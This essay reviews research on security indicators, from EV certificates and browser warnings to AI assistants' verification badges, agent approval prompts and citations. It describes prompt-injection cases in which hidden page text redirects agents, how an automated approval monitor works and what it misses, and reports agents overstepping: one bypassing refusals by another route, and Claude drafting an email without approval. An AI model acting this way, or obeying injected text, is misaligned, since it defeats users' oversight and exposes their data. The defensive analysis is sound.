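| Behaviour on EV sites | Name shown | Name hidden | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted a form, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 |
| Used saved card details when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 |
| Left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 |
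| Started a download, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 |
| Opened the panel of security details | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 |

Only the last row shows a significant difference. The time people spent on EV pages didn't change significantly either.

The intervals around this null result are narrow enough to rule out large effects on form submissions and card details, but not on downloads. Hiding the company's name could have reduced form submissions by at most about 0.3 percentage points, which is less than 1% of them, and the entry of card details by at most about 2%. The interval for downloads allows for a fall of more than a quarter.

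The experiment does not rule out an effect. Forms include search boxes as well as password boxes, so a change confined to passwords would be harder to detect. The name also vanished from every site at once, and someone who noticed might reasonably have concluded that Chrome had changed its design. In a real attack, the name would be missing from one site and present on others. Thompson and colleagues also acknowledge that a missing name might prompt someone to look again at an address that was already suspicious.

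Among the 20 most visited EV sites, people who couldn't see the name made significantly fewer visits to five, which doesn't fit neatly with the other results. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one difference remained significant, but it was fairly large, at 14.3 visits per user instead of 18.6. The paper doesn't name this site, so outsiders can't check whether it was unusual. The researchers also didn't adjust the counts for how much each group browsed overall, which could have pushed several sites in the same direction.

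People opened the panel behind the company's name about twelve times as often when the name was visible, but they used the controls inside hardly any more often. Perhaps they were curious about the company, or perhaps they clicked the name by accident because it was large.

Only about 6% of page visits in the study were to EV sites, which helps explain why so few people reacted when the name was missing. The name was always missing on the other 94%, nearly always for harmless reasons. Users could learn something from a missing name only if they remembered that the site normally had one.

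### How people read names and addresses

Thompson and colleagues also ran surveys to learn what people looked at. They showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. The company's name appeared with the correct country code, with no code, or with the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. People felt equally comfortable logging in whichever they saw. No more than 8% in any group remarked on a strange code, and one of those people still thought the page "seems legit". People mostly explained their comfort by mentioning the familiar page, its layout or the lock.

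A second survey, of 595 people, compared two versions of Safari's address bar, one showing the site's domain and one showing only the company's verified name. Overall, respondents were about equally comfortable with both, but 13% of the American comments on the name-only version complained that the address was missing, compared with 4% for the domain version.

People aren't very good at checking web addresses. The part that identifies the owner comes at the end of the domain, just before the first single slash, so the address accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com belongs to TinyURL, a link-shortening service. When Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google sign-in page at this address, 85% identified the site as Google. Some may have been describing the page, since the question didn't mention the address. But most people also said they would feel comfortable logging in, and none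 of the six alternative address bar designs, including one that displayed only "tinyurl.com", changed this significantly.

According to Thompson and colleagues, *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, by Xiong, Proctor and colleagues, found a modest improvement when participants were told to check the address bar, but no detectable benefit from highlighting the domain.

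People often misread web addresses even when they pay attention to them. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed 94 people web addresses without any surrounding page and asked which site each one led to. Participants identified 93% of genuine addresses but only 40% of disguised ones. Only 16% consistently relied on the domain, while others looked for a familiar company name anywhere in the address. Yet 96% thought their own methods protected them well enough.

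### Real certificates with misleading names

Even users who looked for the company name could be deceived, as the security researcher Ian Carroll showed in 2017. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got an EV certificate for it. The payments company Stripe, Inc is incorporated in Delaware. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bram.us, 2018) quotes Carroll as saying that the process took less than an hour of work and cost about $177. *12th December 2017* (Willison, 2017) notes that Safari at that time displayed the company's name in place of the address. An attacker therefore wouldn't have needed a convincing domain to deceive Safari users.

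Helme points out in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that the certificate was valid and that company names needn't be unique. Each American state keeps its own register of companies, according to Typewritten's *Final part of phishing with EV*. Another researcher got an EV certificate for a company named "Identity Verified", so a browser would have shown visitors those words where the owner's name appears.

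Accurate names could be confusing too. On the personal finance site Mint, browsers displayed the name of its owner, "Intuit Inc.", which a cautious customer might have taken as a sign of fraud.

Certificate authorities could have made some of these tricks harder. DigiCert (2018) described checking each new request against the EV certificates it had already issued and contacting the existing holder if the names matched. This would protect a company that already had an EV certificate from DigiCert, but it couldn't settle which of two lawfully registered companies deserved the name.

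Even a unique name would not show that its owner was honest. Hunt (2019), in *PayPal's Beautiful Demonstration of Extended Validation FUD*, notes that the EV rules specifically exclude any assurance that it is safe to do business with the named company.

### Browsers remove the name, and then the lock

Apple stopped showing the company name in Safari in 2018. Chrome 77 and Firefox 70 followed in 2019, moving it into a panel that users had to open. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained that users didn't seem to make safer choices because of the name. The name also took up space, could be confusing, and conflicted with Google's plan to treat secure connections as normal instead of advertising them. Chromium cautioned that no single study proved EV completely ineffective or impossible to improve. That caution seems right, since the laboratory studies were small and the field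 experiment couldn't observe real attacks. The case against the display therefore rests on the agreement between results from quite different methods.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gave similar reasons in *Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019) and added that nobody had fixed the problem Carroll had demonstrated. In the discussion that followed, Jakob Bohm, who worked for a software company, argued that browsers had caused that problem by omitting details such as the state where a company was registered. Showing the state would have distinguished the two Stripes for anyone who read it. But few people would probably have noticed the wrong state, since most people in Thompson and colleagues' survey overlooked the wrong country.

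The certificate industry objected more broadly. Callan (2019), in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*, wrote on behalf of Sectigo, a large certificate authority, that almost no phishing sites used EV, while phishing on sites with ordinary certificates was growing quickly. Callan argued that some users understood the EV indicator, that web addresses were a poor alternative, and that browsers should improve the indicator's design and teach people to use it. Callan added that phishing filters react only after a scam has started, when some people may already have lost money.

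Research supports the first claim. In *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019) studied the link between EV certificates and abused domains. Sectigo sponsored the work and announced the result in *Study finds 99 percent probability that websites with company branded address bars*. But a low rate of abuse among EV sites doesn't show that the display protected anyone. Most sites without EV are honest too, and the theory depended on what people did when the name was missing. Scammers may have avoided EV because their victims didn't look for it. If people had come to rely on the name, scammers would have had more reason to get a certificate.

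Callan answers that the authority would revoke a scammer's certificate and refuse to issue another. Comodo CA, as Sectigo was then called, revoked the "Stripe, Inc" certificate in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. The next month, Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that a different authority had issued one to the same Kentucky company. Carroll wasn't running a scam, so the authorities might have coordinated better against a real criminal, but a ban by one authority didn't bind the others.

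The point about users who did understand EV is harder to dismiss. The Chrome experiment suggests that there were few of them, but they now have to open a panel to find what they could once see at a glance.

Google eventually removed the lock too. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome 117 would replace it with an icon associated with settings. By then, more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites. Only 11% of participants in Google's research understood precisely what the lock meant.

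That figure seems to come from *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), a survey of 1,880 people by von Zezschwitz and two colleagues at Google. Between 23% and 44% of respondents mentioned the lock when judging whether a site was trustworthy, and those people said a missing lock would put them off a purchase. Schechter and colleagues' participants were not deterred when the lock was actually missing. But the lock may have done more harm when present, because people who took it as a sign of honesty would have found it on a scammer's site too.

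### The browser's frame and the page

Page content can also imitate the browser's own indicators. The browser controls the frame of the window, which holds the tabs and address bar, and the website controls the area below. *The Line of Death* (2017), a text/plain post by someone who worked on Internet Explorer, explains that a site can make its area look like anything, including another browser. Indicators in the frame are safer, though a site still chooses the page title, icon and domain name shown there.

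The post describes a meeting around the launch of EV with a large financial company that was considering selling the certificates. The company's staff had passed a screenshot of a picture-in-picture attack around their whole information security department, and nobody could tell it was one. The blog's author spotted it immediately because the outer window looked like Windows Vista and the inner one looked like Windows XP.

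Phillip Hallam-Baker of VeriSign, which sold certificates, responded to Jackson and colleagues' paper by arguing that fake windows were an attack on Internet Explorer's display rather than on the idea of EV (Hallam-Baker, 2007). This is technically correct because the attacker never obtains a false certificate, but users see only the display. Staikos (2007) replied that only a customisable browser could prevent the trick, unless users carefully examined the windows around it. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, however, fake windows in the wrong colours fooled people as often as matching ones. Most participants had trouble seeing the difference even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards.

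Many people don't know about the boundary between the browser's frame and the page. Felt and colleagues mention an earlier study in which several participants thought a lock icon mattered more inside the page than in the frame. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* says that Google's research found the same lack of understanding, and that familiarity, logos and account names influence people more than where something appears. The boundary still helps those who know about it, because they can check the part of the frame that a website can't draw over, except when the site fills the whole screen.

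A chat window has a frame, with a menu and a box for typing, but it lacks such a boundary where it would be most useful. The assistant's own words, relayed text and any label attached to them share one column. Microsoft's Outlook.com had this problem when it displayed its trusted-sender notice in the same area as the email itself, and phishers began putting copies of the notice at the top of their messages. A web page could likewise include a tick and the words "Verified source", and an assistant might repeat them in its summary, much as ChatGPT repeated the fake account notice in Permiso's tests.

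An assistant's software can limit how relayed content looks, which is one advantage over browsers, which have to let websites draw more or less what they like. The company behind the assistant could reserve a particular shape for its own badges, prevent text in an answer from producing it, and block images from summarised pages. An attacker could then copy only the wording. That might still fool readers, since they would have to know what a real badge looked like and notice the difference.

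Chromium points out that a fake permission prompt does limited harm, because the browser controls permissions and clicking "Allow" on the fake doesn't grant any. A badge works only by influencing the reader's judgment, so a convincing copy is as effective as the original.

### "Verified" badges on relayed content

An assistant could put a "verified" badge beside relayed content when it has confirmed the publisher. Judging by EV's record, few readers would become more careful when the badge was missing. Most relayed content probably wouldn't have one, just as most web pages had no company name in the address bar.

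Readers who did notice a badge might well misunderstand it. The assistant could confirm that the tyre shop is a registered business without checking whether tyres need replacing every four years. A "verified" badge would then be accurate about the shop but misleading about the advice, just as the lock was accurate about the connection but misleading about the site. Naming the shop would be better, because "Dave's Tyres" at least shows the reader that the source sells tyres. Carroll's experience also suggests that a dishonest publisher could get a genuine badge for little more than the cost of registering a company.

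These predictions are better supported for missing badges than for visible ones. The Chrome experiment removed an indicator from sites people were already visiting, often ones they knew well. It didn't add one to unfamiliar material, where readers have more reason to wonder about the source. A badge beside a sentence is also closer to what people are reading than a name in the address bar, so more of them may notice it. The browser studies can't show whether they would then believe the sentence more, or whether it would deserve that.

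Chromium advises developers to warn users about problems rather than reassure them when there are none. Attackers usually gain less from copying a warning than from copying a trust badge, although some scammers use fake virus alerts to sell bogus technical support. An assistant that followed this advice would leave most relayed text unmarked and warn the user when its software detected a problem, such as a notice about the user's account that came from a summarised page.

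## Security warnings and AI agents' approval prompts

An assistant that marks relayed text only when there is a problem relies on users heeding its warnings. Early browser experiments suggested that nearly everyone ignored warnings, but in later records of real browsing, most people turned back. Whether users heed warnings is now also a question for AI agents, which send emails, edit files and run commands for their users. Agents often ask for approval before acting, and the action they propose may have originated in a web page or email they read.

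### Habituation and reasonable doubt

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. People who move next to a railway line stop noticing the trains without deciding to. Similarly, someone who has dismissed the same warning fifty times may click "Continue" without reading it.

People can also ignore a warning for a good reason. Suppose an office worker's browser shows a warning every morning about the printer's settings page. The worker reads and understands the warning, but judges it to be false because the page has always been harmless, and carries on.

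The two problems need different remedies. A new design might regain the attention of someone who has tuned the warning out, but the office worker would read the new version and reach the same conclusion. Fewer false alarms would help with both. It's often hard to tell which problem a person has, because people click quickly in both cases. Someone may also reasonably decide that a certain kind of warning isn't worth reading, and then behave as if they were habituated.

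A calculation shows why that decision can be sensible. Suppose that 1 warning in 1,000 is a true alarm. The average number of needless interruptions before each useful one is

(1 − 0.001) ÷ 0.001 = 999.

Someone who saw one such warning a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for a real one. If each takes ten seconds to read, the 999 false alarms take about 2 hours and 46 minutes. Reading them all is worthwhile only if stopping the real threat saves more trouble than that, as it would for a stolen bank password but not for a problem that takes an hour to fix. A reader who recognises only half of the real threats spends twice as long, about five and a half hours, for each one stopped.

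Experience can also mislead people about the risk. Of those who see 1,000 of these warnings, about 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000) will never see a true alarm, and could easily conclude that there aren't any.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

The best-known early experiment compared active and passive warnings. Egelman (2007) explained while the work was under way that an active warning interrupts the user and forces a decision. Passive warnings often go unnoticed, and people who do notice them tend to trust the look of the web page more than the warning.

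In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent phishing emails to 60 people who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Nearly all (97%) fell for at least one. Of the people who then saw an active warning in the browser, 79% heeded it. Only 13% (one participant) closed the window after a passive warning, which was statistically indistinguishable from no warning. Only about eight people can therefore have seen the passive warning, but the difference between the two kinds of warning is large enough to be convincing anyway.

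Sunshine and colleagues (2009) studied certificate warnings, which appear when a browser can't confirm that it has reached the right site. In a laboratory, the warnings they designed worked better than existing ones, but too many people still took risks with every version. They suggested that browsers show fewer warnings, by blocking clearly unsafe connections and showing none when nothing was wrong.

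Studies like these fed a widespread belief that users ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, later used field data from Chrome and Firefox on more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, they continued past a third of Firefox's and most of Chrome's.

Most of the apparent conflict comes from changes in the warnings. According to TechCentral.ie's *Study finds Internet users actually heed browser warnings*, the pessimistic view rested on studies published between 2002 and 2009, and browsers had since replaced toolbars that warned of phishing with full-page warnings. Laboratory and field results for interruptive phishing warnings are similar, since the 79% of laboratory participants who heeded them in 2008 falls between the 75% and 90% implied by the browser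 data.

False alarms probably explain some of the rest. Certificate warnings often result from a harmless mistake by a site's owner, whereas a phishing warning usually means the site is on a list of known scams, so Firefox users would have had good reason to click past certificate warnings more often. But the two warnings also differed in appearance and wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false alarms.

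Adherence, the share of people who do what a warning advises, isn't the same as good judgment. Someone who continues past a false alarm has made the right choice, and someone who turns back may not have understood the warning. When Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in 2015, they largely failed to improve people's understanding of it, but many more people chose the safe option. The researchers credited this to "opinionated design". The safe choice was a prominent button and users had to look for the option to continue, so the warning worked even for people who didn't understand it.

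Vance and colleagues (2018) tracked habituation over time, which most earlier studies had not done. Using brain scans and eye tracking, they found that attention to warnings fell over a working week and partly recovered between days. In a field experiment lasting several weeks, people became less likely to heed permission warnings while installing phone apps, but adherence fell more slowly when the warnings' appearance kept changing. This supports the idea that people had stopped looking at the warnings, because a new border or colour gives no new reason to believe them.

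Habituation isn't always the main reason people proceed past a warning. Reeder and colleagues (2018) asked Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings just after they had appeared. The users gave many reasons for continuing, such as already knowing the site, and no single cause stood out. This makes sense if most people see full-page browser warnings only occasionally. The repeated warnings in Vance and colleagues' study are closer to what users of AI agents experience.

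### How often people approve an agent's actions

An approval prompt appears when an agent tries to do something that its settings don't already allow, such as deleting a file. The software pauses, describes the action, and offers choices such as "Allow once" and "Always allow". A browser warning suggests that something is wrong, but most approval prompts concern ordinary steps in a task the user requested, and refusing one holds up the task.

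Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure shows that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But people may reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently, which happens less often with a single command.

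In a controlled test, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This looks a lot like habituation, since anyone who read the prompt should have seen that it was different from the others. But the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. In the bank experiment, people using their own accounts were more cautious than those playing a role, so Claude Code's real users might do better. The early and late figures also come from different testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. If people who click through prompts quickly tend to reach their fiftieth sooner, part of the decline comes from differences between the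 testers rather than habituation.

Anthropic published the results to support replacing most of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check, called auto mode. It began doing so on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It does less well on subtler cases. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and Anthropic cautioned that it was no substitute for careful human review of critical systems. Still, even an imperfect check can easily outperform people if they really do catch only about one dangerous command in seven.

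People describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
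| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Salerno and colleagues suspect that the last figure is too low because it was self-reported. Their interviews include examples of both habituation and deliberate choice. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

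The practitioners also look more closely at requests that seem risky. Most (76.6%) do so when an agent wants to write, delete or gain greater control of the computer, and nearly all (98.1%) are more willing to approve requests that only read information. This is a sensible way to avoid accidental damage, but reading is how a stranger's instructions in relayed content reach the agent. A request to open a web page looks harmless, and the dangerous request may come several steps later.

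### When prompts failed to protect files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Some describe real losses, such as a wiped drive, and others describe weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. The user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by switching on "YOLO mode", which turns the prompts off. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. (The two groups overlap.)

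Better wording would not have helped users who had turned the prompts off, though it might have given them less reason to turn them off. Zhong and colleagues argue that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Public reports can't show how common either failure is, since users who read a prompt and stop a bad command have little reason to report it.

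Even an attentive user could have approved the 31 uninformative prompts, because coding agents usually display the command they want to run, not what it will do. Approving "python3 setup.py", for instance, allows whatever code setup.py contains. Zhong and colleagues also describe a case in which a routine command for building a program runs code from a malicious add-on, and that code reads the user's private login key. The user would see only the routine command.

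Of the 290 reports, 21 involved prompt injection. In 130, the model made its own mistake, such as deleting files it was supposed to rename. Most approval prompts therefore have to guard against the agent's mistakes, and a prompt about an action that originated in a stranger's text looks the same.

Zhong and colleagues' solution is a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. The agent can work without asking about each command, and the user reviews the result at the end. The system interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as an attempt to read that login key, and the prompt names the file instead of the command. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But holding changes back can't undo a leak, such as a password the agent has already sent to a stranger.

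### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce interruptions is to let users decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

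One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions by itself and passed the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
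|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach carried out in total | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The group with rules received fewer prompts than the first group but blocked less overreach, by 20.1 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked less than the second group, but that difference was smaller and was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

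Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules rarely allowed or blocked an action outright. They then approved most of what the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. No task that day required private information, so a "never" rule for it would have blocked two kinds of overreach without interfering with any task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was reasonable, since they didn't know what the assistant would do.

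The reason they approved so much is less clear. People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see prompts may have been more permissive. That can't explain the whole difference, because the table's last row also counts the actions that rules blocked. Having written rules may have made people feel that someone had already checked the remaining requests. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with secretly compromised agents, where people who saw reminders but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. Yan didn't test this explanation, but participants in all three groups felt equally in control, even though one group was less well protected.

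Software could also learn the rules from a user's past decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that agents use far more kinds of data than phone apps do, so asking about each one quickly becomes tiresome. They asked 205 people what data an assistant should share in various situations, and built a system that predicted 85.1% of their answers correctly. But these were considered answers in a survey, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals at work may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system trained on decisions in Claude Code, where the approval rate is 97%, might mostly learn to approve requests.

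### Prompts that helped people refuse

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on the content of approval prompts. It starts with an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks innocent, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

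In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions in scenarios involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each group of 20 saw a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
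| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last prompt shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It doesn't indicate that this is forbidden, so the user still has to compare the prompt with their instructions.

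Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced approvals of unsafe requests by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so this effect may not be real. It also disappeared for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two prompts.

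These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description. The tasks were different, and so was the frequency of unsafe requests. Someone who sees an unsafe request every other time has good reason to keep checking, and twelve decisions leave little time for habituation.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests to real users was unsafe, and they refused at the rates in the table. With the short description, they would refuse about 83 harmless requests in every 1,000 and have a 45% chance of stopping the unsafe one. Stating the consequence would raise that chance to 76%, but users would refuse about 142 harmless requests and spend around nine hours reading the 1,000 prompts instead of four and a half. They would almost certainly start approving more quickly, so a prompt this detailed makes sense only for a few important actions.

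The best argument for making approval prompts rare is that full-page browser warnings are rare and many people heed them, while approval prompts are frequent and Anthropic's testers caught less as they saw more prompts. But Yan's results show that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. The remaining prompts also need to be about actions that are more likely to be dangerous, or people will still be right to expect that nothing is wrong.

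Specific choices seem to help too. Ordinary prompts often offer "Always allow" for a whole tool, so someone who lets an agent email a brochure may also be letting it email any file to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers narrower permissions, such as sending files from one folder to one recipient. In a test with 16 people, participants chose these narrow standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose the broad ones in an ordinary prompt. This doesn't show that they recognised dangerous requests any better. But with a narrow permission, an agent that later tried to send a private file to a stranger would have to ask again, even if the user hadn't foreseen this.

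A safe default is harder to provide for an agent than for a browser. A user who turns back from a suspicious website usually loses little, but refusing an agent's request may leave the work unfinished. Refusal may not even stop the agent. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action, and showing whether an action can be undone. Zhong and colleagues' file system goes further by making changes reversible, so inattentive users lose nothing if they don't accept any.

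### Where the proposed action came from

Approval prompts don't necessarily show users whether an action was their own idea, the agent's or a stranger's. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a price for new tyres and email it to their partner. The tyre shop's page contains hidden text telling AI systems to copy such emails to the shop. A prompt that listed both recipients would give a careful user a chance to notice the second one. But nothing would show that the address came from the shop's page, so the user might assume the agent had found it in their contacts.

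*From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) describes the same gap in agents that operate Android phones. The phone can confirm which app is making a request, but this doesn't show where the request's content came from. The agent may have taken a message's recipient or text from something it read on the screen, and a trusted app can display text written by a stranger.

The main commercial agents don't seem to fill this gap. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five of them in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They describe frequent prompts, and automatic reviews that users could barely see or control, but no prompt that showed where a proposed action came from. Claude, for example, once created an email draft without asking while set to "Needs approval", then said it had inferred permission from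 the user's request. Michael and Roesner weren't looking specifically for signs of origin. These products also change quickly, so one may have added such signs since.

Some research prototypes come closer. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the stated consequence traces the attachment back to the raw invoices but doesn't mention the supplier's note that led the agent to copy them. Showing users their original instructions helps indirectly, because they can see that they never asked for the full invoices. The experiment added those instructions and the log of earlier steps together, so it can't separate their effects.

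Approval prompts could probably label the source of email addresses, links and account numbers. Software could check whether the detail appears in the user's request, in their contacts or only on a page the agent has read. The prompt could then show "This address came from Dave's Tyres, not from you". An action such as deleting a folder would be harder to label if a page had suggested it without supplying any of its details.

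Such a label could easily become routine, because agents legitimately take many details from what they read. If the user had asked the agent to book a fitting, the shop's address would be the right one to use. Labelling every detail from a web page would mostly produce false alarms, so it would be better to interrupt users only when such a detail determines where their money or private information goes.

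Anthropic's automated check deliberately excludes much of the evidence about origin. It receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not the pages Claude has read, so that text on a page can't influence its approvals. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the check can't distinguish a job name Claude took from a search result from one it made up. A separate check looks for suspicious instructions in web pages and files, and adds a warning to the material Claude reads when it finds any. Anthropic describes no matching notice for the user, who might want to know that a page contained suspicious instructions for their agent.

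## Citations and confidence labels on AI answers

Approval prompts rarely show where a proposed action came from, but AI answers often show the source of a claim with a link or a numbered citation. A citation lets readers open the source and check the claim. It also signals that checking is possible, which can reassure people who never open the source. For example, an assistant might put a small "1" after its sentence about replacing tyres every four years. Readers who click on it reach Dave's Tyres and may become suspicious, but those who don't may assume there is good evidence for the claim.

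### Links that raised trust even when one was bad

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several such signals on 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated every answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

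One group saw plain text and knew that an AI had written it. The other groups saw the same text with one change. The table shows how far their average ratings differed from those of the plain-text group.

| Change to the answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of well or poorly supported statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| A line giving the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
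| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links had a small effect on trust, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). The evidence for it is also weaker than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. As a check, Li and Aral randomly shuffled participants between the groups 500 times. In 3% of the shuffles, the difference in trust was as large as the one for links, so the effect is probably real.

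For people who saw links, the researchers also replaced one link in three of seven answers with a broken link or one that led to an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, and the 95% interval (roughly −0.05 to +0.01) rules out a substantial fall. The researchers left two of the nine answers out of this test because Google's references were already faulty. One answer about fighting inflation cited an article about fighting deflation.

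Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invented, but their test was narrower. Only one link in an answer was bad, so a reader could have opened the others without finding a problem. Most people probably opened few links anyway, since adding links raised the total number of clicks on the page, including those on the rating buttons, by only about one for every three answers. Links also added about six seconds of reading time per answer, mostly on the first few answers.

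A made-up popularity figure affected trust more than the links did. The figure, shown in a line about helpfulness, was a random percentage from 5% to 35% or from 65% to 95%. Low figures reduced trust by 0.21 points compared with high ones, and the effects of low and high figures largely cancelled out in the group's average.

The last row of the table is relevant to credibility transfer because people read identical text and only its supposed origin changed. They trusted the AI version slightly less than the ordinary search result, but a gap this large appeared in 27% of the random shuffles and could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that they were less willing to share the AI version. AI search therefore seems to have given the text no more credibility than a search engine would. But a search engine is also a proximate source, and nobody saw the same words on the original web page,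 so we can't tell from the experiment whether either one made the text more believable than it would have been there.

### Relevant and random citations

The philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust offers one reason an unopened link might reassure people. Trusting someone partly means giving up the chance to monitor them, as when we leave a mechanic to do a repair unwatched. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chatbots in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They expected people to trust an answer more when they could check it, and those who did check to have less trust.

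In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own, and it answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some of those with citations got links to relevant pages, while others got links to pages the software picked at random from those it had found for earlier participants' questions. Citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed the web address.

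Even the relevant pages came from a Google search for the text of the answer, which the researchers' software ran after ChatGPT had responded. They were not ChatGPT's sources, but a reader could not have known this.

Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with one or five citations than with none, but not significantly higher with five than with one. If citations raise trust mainly by showing that an answer can be checked, one may be enough.

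Ding and colleagues say the increase held even when citations were random. Their figures give this less support than it needs. In their main analysis, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and trust was 0.268 points lower when the citations were random. Random citations therefore put trust above no citations at all by

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points.

This is probably too small to distinguish from no effect. In the only direct comparison, answers with random citations that people had hovered over averaged 7.55, not significantly lower than the 7.73 for answers without citations.

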